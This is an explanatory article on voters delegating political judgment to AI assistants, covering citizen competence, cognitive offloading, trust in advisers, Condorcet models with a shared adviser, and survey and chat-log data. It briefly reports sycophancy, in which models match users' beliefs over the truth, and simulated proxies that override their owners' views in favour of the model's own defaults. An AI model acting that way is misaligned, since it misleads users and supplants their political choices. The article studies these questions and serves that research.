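# Delegating political judgment to AI assistants and its effect on citizen competence

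## What is handed over, and what citizens are supposed to be able to do

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks through ordinary conversation. Some voters now ask them what a policy would do, how two candidates differ, and sometimes how to vote. These voters delegate political judgment, meaning they let the assistant do part of the work, anywhere from finding facts to choosing the vote. Voters have long delegated to parties, newspapers, unions and well-informed friends, but a single AI assistant can help with any part of the work, on any issue, in private and at almost no cost.

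Citizen competence is the knowledge, reasoning skill, sense of when to doubt and willingness to make an effort that a citizen brings to political choices. Giovanola argued in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (2026) that citizens who rely on AI to form and revise their political knowledge may lose confidence in their own abilities and come to depend on systems whose criteria they do not understand. Delegation could also weaken democratic oversight of AI, which is citizens' control, through votes, representatives and public pressure, over how companies and governments build and use it.

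### One ballot question, five requests

On November 3, 2026, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, decided whether to allow data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, on a large tract of city land called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Under the city charter, as the City of Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1 Explanation and Digest* explains, the land may serve only a short list of purposes, among them recreation, solar power and a desert tortoise preserve, and any new use needs the voters' approval. Nearly 71 percent voted no, as Heath (2026) reported in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*

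A Boulder City voter could have asked an assistant this question in at least five ways, each leaving the voter less to do than the one above it.

| Step | What the voter asks | What the voter still does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the facts | How much of the valley is open to building, and what may the city lease it for now? | Works out what the measure means, looks for arguments, weighs them, decides, votes |
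| Explain the measure | What happens if yes wins, and what happens if no wins? | Looks for arguments, weighs them, decides, votes |
| Set out both sides | What are the best arguments for and against? | Weighs the arguments, decides, votes |
| Recommend a vote | I care about water and low taxes. How should I vote? | Accepts or rejects the advice, votes |
| Act for me | You know my views. Deal with this one. | Checks afterwards, perhaps |

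Citizens can look up most of the facts. For example, the city's digest gives the area that a conservation easement closes to development, which is more than 86,000 of the tract's 100,000-odd acres. Explaining the measure also requires understanding what each vote would do. A yes vote would have permitted the city council to sign leases for data centers without obliging it to sign any, and a no vote left the rules for the rest of the city unchanged. The second point was easy to miss. The Boulder City Review, a local newspaper, reported that the question did not apply to Townsite Solar 2, a disputed data center project outside the tract, so a resident who voted no to stop that project would have misread the ballot.

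When a voter asks for both sides, the assistant also has to choose what to include. In *Volunteers Needed for Ballot Question Committee* (2026), the city sought residents to write the official arguments. In its own digest, the city described lease income, low taxes and water-saving cooling but mentioned no drawbacks. An assistant that summarised only the digest could therefore give a one-sided account even if every sentence in it were true.

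At the "recommend a vote" step, the assistant also weighs the considerations, whether or not it knows what the voter cares about. Voting advice applications come close to this step. These websites compare a user's answers on policy questions with the parties' positions and rank the parties. "Act for me" is still largely a proposal for binding votes. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reflects the citizen's opinions and votes on each piece of legislation. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a milder form that already exists, a public platform on which an agent learns a user's views through an interview and then takes part in deliberations while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct the result at any time.

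Engineers have long divided up automated work in a similar way. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Finding the facts belongs to acquisition, explaining the measure and setting out both sides belong to analysis, and the two remaining steps match selecting and carrying out. Each function can be automated fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others. Voters can also delegate these functions separately, up to a point. A voter can leave all the fact-finding to an assistant and still make the whole decision, but one who asks only for a recommendation has also delegated the fact-finding and weighing behind it, and may never see either.

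### The parts of citizen competence

Whether any of this matters depends on what citizens ought to be able to do. Lupia, in *Necessary Conditions for Improving Civic Competence*, treated competence as a technical skill, the ability to accomplish a well-defined task. On this view it makes little sense to call a person competent or incompetent at politics in general. His example of a competent vote is the one a person would cast if she knew where the candidates stood on a defined list of major policy debates. She might cast that same vote without knowing the positions, by following a party label or a trusted adviser. Political scientists call such a cue a shortcut, because it stands in for detailed knowledge. (Ballot questions like Boulder City's usually carry no party label, so voters have to look harder for one.)

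Citizen competence has at least five parts that researchers can measure separately. Factual knowledge is the easiest to test, with quiz questions, and probably the easiest to overrate. Lupia argues that before researchers infer from a wrong answer that someone will vote badly, they must show that the missing fact was necessary, meaning that no other set of facts would have led to the same competent vote. Voters can do almost all their tasks without knowing the name of the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court, but they are much more likely to need to know what a yes vote would legally permit.

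Knowing where parties and candidates stand is a different kind of knowledge. Researchers measure it by asking people to place parties on an issue and checking the answers against the parties' actual positions. It helps voters find a party with high congruence, meaning one whose positions closely match their own on the issues they care about. A voter can have a view on an issue without knowing where the candidates stand on it. This may have happened in Boulder City, where the electorate that rejected data centers also re-elected a mayor who had expressed openness to one, according to Heath. Some residents may have known the mayor's position and cared more about other things, while others may not have known it. Researchers could tell the two groups apart only by asking residents what the mayor's position was.

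Reasoning about trade-offs is harder to score, because people can reasonably disagree about the right balance. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001) avoided this problem in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*. In survey experiments on health-care reform, they asked people how much they wanted of several goals that no policy could fully achieve together. They then checked whether respondents limited their demands on any of the goals or asked for nearly everything, without grading the balance anyone chose. A similar test in Boulder City would have asked residents about lease income, property taxes, water use and open desert, and checked whether they gave anything up.

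Knowing when to doubt a source means relying on it when it is right and questioning it when it is wrong. With machines, the characteristic failure is automation bias, which Giovanola describes as deferring to automated outputs even when contradictory evidence calls for scrutiny. An experimenter can test whether people know when to doubt a machine by mixing false answers among true ones. The test has to count true answers rejected as well as false answers accepted, because a person who distrusts everything will reject every false answer.

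The last item on the list is willingness to make an effort, which researchers can observe in how long people spend on a question, which sources they open and when they give up. Kuklinski and colleagues complained that students of public opinion had almost entirely overlooked it. They reasoned that if nobody tells people that goals conflict, trying harder should not help much, because they do not know what to work on. If somebody lays out the real options plainly, even fairly unmotivated people should cope, because the thinking has already been done. Effort should therefore matter most in between, when people have a hint that they cannot have everything but must work out the rest. An assistant that sets out the options can move a voter from this middle case to the one where little effort is needed. The voter may then make a good decision, but it will be little evidence of what they could have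 managed alone.

Which part deserves most attention also depends on what one wants from democracy. In *Rethinking Citizen Competence*, Klein and Porter (2025) distinguished three democratic values and argued that each calls for different abilities. Reliability requires citizens to have an adequate grasp of contested facts. Accountability requires them to connect political decisions with their consequences, so that they can credit or blame the right people. Inclusive equality depends more on an accurate idea of what fellow citizens believe and intend. A quiz about institutions would measure that last ability poorly.

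### When offloading costs something

Psychologists call the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert gave the standard definition in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), with examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. A shopper who writes a list instead of memorising groceries loses nothing of value as long as the list is to hand. But *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025) explains that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that calculators do adults little or no harm because they already know how to do the sums.

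*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for asking an aid for the complete answer instead of for help in reaching it. For example, a pupil stuck on adding two fractions can ask an assistant how to find a common denominator or ask for the sum. Either request saves mental work, but asking for the sum removes the practice the homework was meant to provide. Maier and colleagues conclude that offloading is not harmful in itself, and that its effect depends on what a person hands over relative to the skill the task should build.

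The harm can take more than one form. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review on the training of doctors, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had, from never-skilling, the failure to develop it in the first place. A driver who once knew the town by heart but can no longer cross it without satellite navigation shows deskilling, while someone who has followed the navigation since their first driving lesson and never learned the streets shows never-skilling. The review also mentions mis-skilling, in which errors in the aid's output reinforce bad habits. Researchers look for deskilling and never-skilling in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does once the aid is gone, as when the drivers cross town with their phones switched off.

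Testing people without an AI assistant is useful even if they will nearly always carry one, because somebody has to judge whether its advice is good. A voter who relies on the same assistant to make that judgment has no independent check on the advice.

In Boulder City, looking up the acreage resembles writing a shopping list. Weighing lease income against the desert seems more like the fractions, if political judgment is a skill that grows with practice. Older voters are also at risk of never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced doctor can still be a beginner with an unfamiliar condition, and a resident who has voted for forty years is presumably a beginner too if they have never had to think about data centers. The comparison also depends on what the voter would otherwise have done. A resident who would have left the question blank or copied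 a neighbor's vote loses no practice by asking an assistant.

### From delegation to public control

The worry involves four steps: people delegate political judgment, they practise it less, they become worse at it, and public control of power suffers. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) covers the early steps, warning that citizens who outsource opinion formation may develop less coherent preferences and become less able to reason independently. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) extends the argument to the displacement of human participation over time. The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold, and each step needs its own evidence.

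Researchers can use surveys and chat logs to test whether people delegate at all. A good survey covers a representative sample but relies on people's memory and honesty. Many respondents would struggle to say whether an assistant had explained a measure or in effect recommended a vote. Logs preserve the exact request, so a researcher can place it on the scale of delegation, but they usually contain much less information about who made the request and whether that person later voted.

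To find out whether people practise political judgment less when they have an assistant, researchers need to know what those people would have done without one. The cleanest way is to give a random half of a group access to an assistant before an election and record how much everyone reads, discusses and works out for themselves. Usage figures alone are not enough, because a voter may use an assistant in addition to the newspaper, or may read more because the assistant made the subject easier to understand.

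To find out whether ability has fallen, researchers need to test people without the aid, preferably after randomly assigning them to work with or without it. To show deskilling, they also need to measure the skill beforehand to confirm that people had it. To show never-skilling, they need to compare people who learned with the aid to similar people who learned without it. An experiment lasting an hour can detect an immediate effect, but detecting a lasting one takes months of repeated tests, or studies of workers who have used automation on the job for years. A survey that compares heavy and light users at a single moment does not establish a decline in skill, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges in reviewing such work. People who already found reasoning difficult may use assistants more.

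The link from ability to public control is the hardest to test, and common sense is a poor guide to it. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) used formal models to show that better-informed or more rational voters sometimes improve democratic performance and sometimes worsen it, because politicians adjust to the voters they face. For example, if residents watched lease income closely, a council might pursue it and neglect whatever they did not watch. Test scores therefore cannot replace evidence about government. Researchers would have to compare places or elections where voters relied on assistants to different degrees, and see whether officials who performed badly still lost office and whether policy still followed what the public wanted.

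Public control could also suffer without anyone losing a skill. If many voters took recommendations from a few assistants that all leaned the same way, their votes would shift in that direction, even though each voter could have reasoned the question through. Researchers can look for this by asking assistants the same political questions many times and comparing the advice with the parties' positions, or by running experiments that measure whether a conversation with an assistant changes how people vote.

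## Arguments about whether citizens need political judgment of their own

How much a decline in citizens' political judgment would matter depends on whether democracy needs that judgment. One tradition in political science holds that democracy can largely work without it, provided voters know whom to follow. Another holds that working out one's own view is part of the purpose of democracy, no matter how good the decisions would be without it. Both positions long predate AI assistants, and they lead to different conclusions about what voters can safely ask an assistant to do.

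### Rational ignorance and shortcuts

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) modelled voters as people who act only when they gain more than they give up. Learning about politics takes time and attention but brings almost no return, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. In a passage from his book of the same year, reproduced by DBx (2017) on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs wrote that the individual's vote is "lost in a sea of other votes". Studying the candidates therefore rarely changes which government a citizen gets, and economists call the decision to stay uninformed for this reason rational ignorance.

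Downs was critical of the outcome, concluding in the same passage that because everyone has this reason to gather little information, elections fail to reflect what citizens would truly consent to. In the article he added that uncertain voters attract persuaders, who supply only the facts that favor their own side and so gain far more influence than one vote would give them. An assistant lets voters get information with almost no effort. A voter who would not spend a week studying an issue may well spend five minutes reading an explanation. But a bare recommendation takes even less attention, and understanding the issue benefits the voter as little as before, so nothing in the model suggests that voters will choose the explanation over the recommendation.

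Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) starts from the same premise but is more optimistic. He compared the voter to an investor in a collective good, whose return depends on what everyone else does. If everyone else spends an extra hour studying the candidates while one person spends it choosing investments, that person gets both better savings and a better government. Voters therefore limit the effort they put into politics, but in Popkin's account they still reason. They treat their party loyalty as a standing decision, try out their opinions on people they trust, and draw conclusions about policy from small gestures. When George Wallace, the Alabama governor who had promised "segregation forever", congratulated a black homecoming queen, voters could infer that something in his position had changed. In the chapter *Acquiring Data*, Popkin described much of this information as a by-product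 of daily life, which people pick up for their own purposes and later apply to politics.

Some of the best-known evidence for shortcuts comes from a study of ballot questions. In 1988, California voters faced five long, technical and competing initiatives on insurance reform. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia reported an exit poll in which voters who knew few details but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like voters who had mastered the details. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, however, argues that shortcuts cannot make up for widespread ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Shortcuts also require some knowledge, since the industry's position helped only people who had heard of it and understood what insurers stood to gain.

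### When an adviser deserves trust

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins worked out when a voter who lacks knowledge can safely take somebody else's word. In their model, as Lupia (2004) summarised it in slides, a voter faces two options and a speaker calls one of them better or worse. The speaker can lie, and the voter is unsure what the speaker knows and wants. She learns something useful only if the speaker has the knowledge she lacks and a reason to share it truthfully.

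Shared interests give a listener reason to believe a speaker. When their interests differ, the listener can still have such a reason if someone might verify the statement, if lying carries a penalty, or if the speaker has visibly made more effort than they would over something minor. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and perjury is a crime. Voters can misjudge these conditions. They decide whom to believe based on the interests and penalties they think exist, but they benefit only if those interests and penalties are real.

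An assistant easily meets the knowledge condition on most national issues, but less surely on a local measure that few people have written about. Its interests are harder to identify. In California, voters knew what insurers wanted, so even people who wanted the opposite could use the industry's position as a guide. An assistant has no comparable stake that voters can identify. The company behind it has several. It wants to keep its customers, and on some questions, such as data centers, it also has a stake in the result of the vote. Keeping customers can conflict with honesty. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) points to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, which may please the user now but does not serve a longer-term interest in accurate information.

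Users can check some of an assistant's answers more easily than others. A Boulder City resident can compare an answer about the legal effect of a yes vote with the city's own explanation in a few minutes. Nobody can check the advice "you should vote no" this way, and the election result does not show who was right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, observe that people are turning to AI especially for questions they cannot reliably assess on their own. Privacy makes the problem worse, because a candidate's rivals can read and attack a union's endorsement but never see what an assistant told one user at home.

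Penalties fall on the company, which can lose customers or face a lawsuit, but only if somebody notices the error. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add that institutions can hold a human summariser to account, and that the biases of many humans tend to cancel out, whereas one model's bias can recur across an enormous number of cases. The condition of costly effort hardly applies. A group that spends heavily on a campaign shows voters that it cares about the result, but an assistant can produce ten careful pages almost as easily as one sentence, so length and polish are no evidence of sincerity. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions therefore give voters fairly good grounds for trusting an assistant's facts and explanations, but much weaker grounds for trusting its recommendations.

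### Participation as education

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that good decisions were not enough. He imagined a despot who governed perfectly on everyone's behalf, and expected the people under such rule to become passive, since few people take the trouble to think when their thoughts will change nothing. He believed that people grew more capable by serving on juries or in parish offices, which obliged them to weigh interests other than their own. Pateman extended the argument to the workplace in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people learn to take part in politics by taking part in decisions, including those at work, and drew on studies of industry that linked having a say at work with a stronger sense of being able to influence politics. In such studies, it is hard to separate the effect of participation from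 the character of the people who seek it out.

On this view, the effort that Downs's voter saves is the valuable part of political participation, though it is less clear how much of that effort voting involves. Mill wrote in his 1840 review of Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* that a political act performed only once every few years leaves a person's mind largely unchanged. By that reasoning, a citizen loses little practice by asking an assistant for a recommendation every second November, but much more by giving up arguments about politics with colleagues and neighbors because an assistant answers faster and never gets annoyed.

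Lafont's objection does not depend on citizens losing any skill. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she criticises proposals that expect citizens to defer blindly, accepting other people's political decisions without being able to judge or contest the reasons for them. Her main targets are rule by experts and giving binding power to small, randomly chosen assemblies of citizens. She argues that people who defer blindly can no longer see their laws as ones they could endorse on reflection, even when the laws are good. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman describes a related worry as alienation: if AI ruled, however well, citizens could not fully see the social world as their own making. An assistant differs from an expert committee because users can ask it for reasons and argue back. Voters who do this are not deferring blindly, though copying the assistant's recommendation onto the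 ballot comes close to it.

Lazar and Manuali turn these concerns into a division of labor. They judge uses of language models by six democratic values:

- equal standing among citizens
- citizens' authorisation of those who hold power
- participation
- compromise between rival interests
- the chance to change one's mind by dealing with opponents
- collective intelligence

Summarising public comments can serve all six, provided the summary is accurate and does not drop rare but important points in favor of common ones. Deciding the outcome is different, because a procedure for settling conflicts has to be simple and open enough for the losers to see why they lost, and nobody can inspect a language model's verdict in that way. They also don't think a voter can hand over participation itself: "One cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent." They would rather have the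 models help citizens find, translate and simplify information, which covers a voter's lighter requests and leaves the decision to the voter.

Defenders of delegation can reply that most citizens have never come close to Mill's ideal. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports extensive ignorance even during the 2000 presidential election, a close and controversial contest that might have led people to learn more. Such voters have little practice in political judgment to lose, and an assistant may leave them better informed. This is a fair reply to critics who compare assisted voters with an imaginary citizen who reads everything.

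The argument works less well for the minority who pay attention to politics. Popkin drew on studies of 1940s elections by Columbia University researchers, who found that voters' discussions with other people shaped how the mass media affected them. Citizens who follow politics closely therefore do some of the thinking for friends who do not. If these citizens began copying an assistant's recommendations, the friends who rely on them would lose something too, even if they had never used an assistant.

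### Proxies that vote for their owners

Schneier and Sanders describe an extreme form of delegation in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They imagine an assistant that learns its owner's politics from past votes and conversations. The proxy would need to consult her only when it was unsure how her existing views applied to a new ballot question, so ballots could carry hundreds of items. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in one legislature. An owner could compare her proxy's guesses with her own answers to judge how far to trust it, and could set how often it must check with her.

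Schneier and Sanders call AI that votes for people far more speculative than AI that advises them, and their deepest worry about it is close to Mill's. They argue that people form their preferences through education, discussion and debate, so a machine can't simply detect preferences that are already finished. Someone who leaves the debate to AI proxies misses that process, and if she comes to believe the machine's account of what she wants, she may lose any conviction of her own.

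In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi is more hopeful, largely because of a low opinion of elected representatives. Bot owners could step in on any matter they chose, and fundamental principles would need separate protection from swings in public opinion. Even with flawless technology, the proposal would leave three problems, which Lavi calls populism, privacy and power. Power is the worst, because leaders would have to win office, build the system and then step aside, and Lavi concedes that people who work hard to gain power seldom want to give it up.

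Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. He doubts that politicians merely process preferences, since they also negotiate, persuade and exercise judgment. But he also argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept rule by AI once AI reliably governed better.

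Designers of proxies also have to decide whether a proxy should mirror its owner's stated views or judge what would be good for her. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his industry, and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Fulay and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on each person's behalf on a range of policies. The models either predicted how the person would vote or estimated, from 0 to 100, how well a yes and a no would serve that person. One version of the second method asked for separate scores for six successive five-year periods, which the researchers added up, varying the weight given to later years. The option with the higher total became the vote.

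When the researchers weighted the long term heavily, the judging proxies generally moved toward expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. With GPT-4o mini, support for allowing genetically modified food rose from 53 to 100 percent of the fictional voters. On contested subjects, the proxies tended to drift toward the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o backed more immigration for 66 percent of the voters when it mirrored them and for 98 percent when it judged their interests. But Claude Sonnet moved away from expert opinion on free trade, which Fulay and colleagues counted among the settled issues. Its support for higher tariffs rose from 63 to 99 percent.

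The exact figures matter less than the difficulty they illustrate, because the voters were invented and companies have since replaced the models. An owner whose proxy overrules her cannot easily tell whether its choice reflected better information or merely its own default. To find out, she would have to think the question through herself. A proxy that mirrors its owner's views also depends on her competence, because it can only copy views she has formed and kept up to date. Lazar and Manuali object that such systems treat preferences as fixed and cut out the encounters with opponents that might change them.

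### When many voters follow one adviser

A large electorate can make up for weak individual judgment. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic proof in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he assumed that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

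In a hypothetical electorate of 1,001 voters who judge independently and are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose some of them stop judging for themselves and follow one assistant that is right 90 percent of the time.

| Voters who follow the assistant | Majority right when the assistant is right | Majority right when the assistant is wrong | Majority right overall |
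|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Almost always | About 93% | About 99.3% |
| 91 | Almost always | About 50% | About 95% |
| 200 | Almost always | Almost never | About 90% |

With 200 followers, the other 801 voters cast about 441 correct votes. If the assistant is right, its followers bring the total to about 641. If it is wrong, the total stays near 441, well short of the 501 needed for a majority. The assistant's choice therefore decides the election. Each follower's accuracy rises from 55 to 90 percent, so a voter who considered only her own accuracy would have good reason to follow the assistant. The average accuracy of the whole electorate also rises, to 62 percent, but the majority's risk of error grows from roughly one in a thousand to one in ten.

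A short derivation gives the point at which this happens. Let *p* be the chance that an independent voter is right and *s* the share of the electorate that follows the assistant. When the assistant is wrong, correct votes can come only from the remaining 1 − *s*, and a fraction *p* of those voters will be right. The majority can be expected to survive the error if

(1 − *s*) × *p* > 1/2, which means *s* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

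If voters are right 55 percent of the time (*p* = 0.55), the critical share is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 percent. If they are right 70 percent of the time, it is about 29 percent. The assistant's own accuracy does not change the critical share, only how often the electorate has to overcome an error by the assistant.

Theorists knew this model long before they applied it to AI, with an "opinion leader" in place of the assistant. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces one of its earliest forms to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who made the leader as accurate as the voters. Karge credits Goodin and Spiekermann with a precise threshold for the case where the two differ, and shows how little dependence it takes to reach it. When leader and voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes equals the square of the chance that a voter follows the leader. A 9 percent chance gives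 a correlation of about 0.008, too small to notice by comparing two voters.

The damage comes from voters sharing one adviser's mistakes, which delegation does not always involve. If the same 200 voters consulted 200 different advisers, each right 90 percent of the time and with unrelated errors, the majority would be right almost every time. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued against several earlier authors that the presence of opinion leaders does not by itself settle whether votes are independent. Competing AI assistants probably fall somewhere between one shared adviser and 200 independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues point out that AI advisers are rarely independent, partly because they share training data and lineage, and that advisers with similar errors can be unanimous and wrong. A voter who gets the same answer from three assistants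 therefore has less confirmation than she may think.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There may be a correct answer to whether data centers would raise Boulder City's revenue, but perhaps not to how much open desert that revenue is worth. Where voters disagree about values, the theorem can't be used to measure the harm a shared adviser might do.

The 99.9 percent is a poor benchmark because real voters are far from independent. A party or a misleading news story can push thousands of them the same way, even though a secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a more realistic theorem, in which even a vast electorate can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share.

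Suppose that news coverage misleads the 1,001 voters in 15 percent of elections, and that each voter then has only a 45 percent chance of being right. Without an assistant, the majority is right in about 85 percent of elections. If 200 voters follow an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in about 90 percent, so the same delegation that did harm in the first example now does some good. A real assistant might be less accurate, since it may have learned much of what it knows from the same news.

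## Surveys and chat logs: how people use assistants for politics

In the hypothetical electorate of 1,001 voters, one assistant's mistakes began to decide elections once about 9 percent of voters followed its advice. Whether real electorates are near that point depends on how many people ask an assistant about politics and how many of them want a recommendation.

### How many voters ask

An early baseline for political chatbot use comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, which surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,024 of them used chatbots. Of these users, 32 percent, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used one to look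 into current affairs or political issues before the election.

The institute also asked where people had got their political information over the previous four weeks. Chatbots were named by 9 percent, television by 54 percent and newspapers by 27 percent. Someone who once asked a chatbot about immigration may remember doing so without thinking of the chatbot as a source. "Current affairs or political issues" is a broad category, and a person could tick it after asking about the news out of curiosity. The 13 percent is probably closer to an upper limit on the share who used a chatbot with their vote in mind.

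These early users were satisfied. Of those who had used a chatbot for political information, 89 percent found it useful and 87 percent found it accurate, although many were presumably asking because they did not already know the answer. About 40 percent said it had affected their voting intentions, mostly by encouraging them to vote. (The same researchers ran randomised trials, in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as web searches did.)

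Chatbot use has since grown, at least in the United States. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, though it had changed the question between the two surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 24 percent of adults used them daily, 42 percent used them to search for information and 13 percent used them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A voter who searches for a candidate's name may therefore read an AI-written answer without asking for one, and a survey about chatbots will not count this.

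Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9 percent of adults in August 2025 got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16 percent did so rarely, for a total of 25 percent. Six months later, when Pew listed news as one of several uses for chatbots, only 13 percent said they used them for it. The gap probably arose because people who seldom get news this way reported it when they could answer "rarely" but left it out when choosing from the list of uses. Chatbots were becoming more popular during those months, so their use for news is unlikely to have halved.

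Pew's most direct figures on elections come from a survey of 5,273 U.S. adults conducted October 12 to 18, 2026, about two weeks before the midterms. The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 8 percent of them said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, or 15 percent of chatbot users. The share was 11 percent among adults under 50 and 4 percent among older adults. Pew then asked those using chatbots for election information what they wanted to know. The last column below multiplies the share who gave each answer by 8 percent.

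| What people sought | Share of those who used chatbots for election information | Approximate share of all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% | 6% |
| A check on something they had heard or read | 71% | 6% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 5% |
| Suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | 40% | 3% |
| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% | 3% |

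About 3 percent of adults wanted help with the choice itself. Only 427 respondents answered these follow-up questions, so the 40 percent figure could be off by nearly six points either way. "Suggestions about how to choose" is also ambiguous, since it covers both people who wanted to be told whom to vote for and people who wanted to know what to look for in a county treasurer. But some people who wanted to learn the candidates' positions may also have received a recommendation.

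Even if all of these people had voted as an assistant advised, they would have made up well under 9 percent of the electorate, and they did not all use the same assistant. But the share may be much higher in particular contests than the national average. Voters told NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that they relied on chatbots for races lower down the ballot, which get little news coverage. Voters also have the fewest other cues in these races, so an assistant's advice could influence them more in a school board election than in a Senate race.

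Pew's survey also ended 16 days before Election Day, so it missed anyone who turned to a chatbot only after that. AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, notes in *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) that many Dutch voters open voting advice applications only days before an election, and it expects chatbot use to follow the same pattern. Before the October 2025 election, AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten percent said they were likely to, 13 percent said they might and 77 percent said it was unlikely. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17 percent were likely to ask, compared with 6 percent of those aged 55 and over. AlgoSoc extrapolated the result to about 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

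American surveys of intentions show a similar gap between age groups. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, in the newsletter caucusai, reports a poll taken before the midterms in which 21 percent of voters under 35 said they would actively seek information from chatbots, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. Among the younger group, social media was far more popular than chatbots, at 69 percent.

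People also seem to view asking a chatbot for facts differently from asking it for a choice. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 American adults, found that 63 percent were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Yet 44 percent reported some political use, most often checking a claim or learning about a current issue. The 44 percent figure looks too high, because it would mean that about nine in ten of the chatbot users in Pew's February survey used them for politics. Verasight worded its question as though everyone did, asking for people's reasons "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and leaving those who never did to pick that answer from the list.

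### What people type

Chat logs don't depend on people remembering how they used an assistant. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, July 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, which together run from April 2023 to October 2025. Two language models sorted the users' messages by whether they concerned politics, what topic they raised and what the user wanted done. Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one message in it was, and 3.9 percent of the conversations were political by this definition.

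The definition of politics was broad, covering courts, taxes, war and immigration as well as practical dealings with the state, such as complaining to an agency or asking about a benefit. Most of the 248,935 political messages were requests for help.

| What the user wanted | Share of political messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Information or explanation | 64.7% | What a policy means, how an institution works |
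| Writing or editing | 13.0% | Speeches, letters and statements, and in one case song lyrics about the history of Native Americans |
| Document processing | 11.8% | Summaries, translations and extracts of political or official texts |
| Opinion or argument | 9.4% | Debate and persuasion, as when one user argued that Vice President Vance was conservative but hardly far-right |
| Everything else | Just over 1% | Help with public agencies, party work, protests and petitions |

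Users stated a political position of their own in only 11.6 percent of the political conversations. Even after Zu excluded messages about government services, document processing and practical help with agencies, requests for information and writing made up 88 percent of the rest.

Very little of this activity concerned voting. In WildChat, the largest collection, 3.3 percent of conversations were political, and elections and voting were the main topic of 4.8 percent of those. That is about 0.16 percent of all conversations, or roughly one in 630. A typical political request in these logs looks more like a question about a benefit form than one about a candidate.

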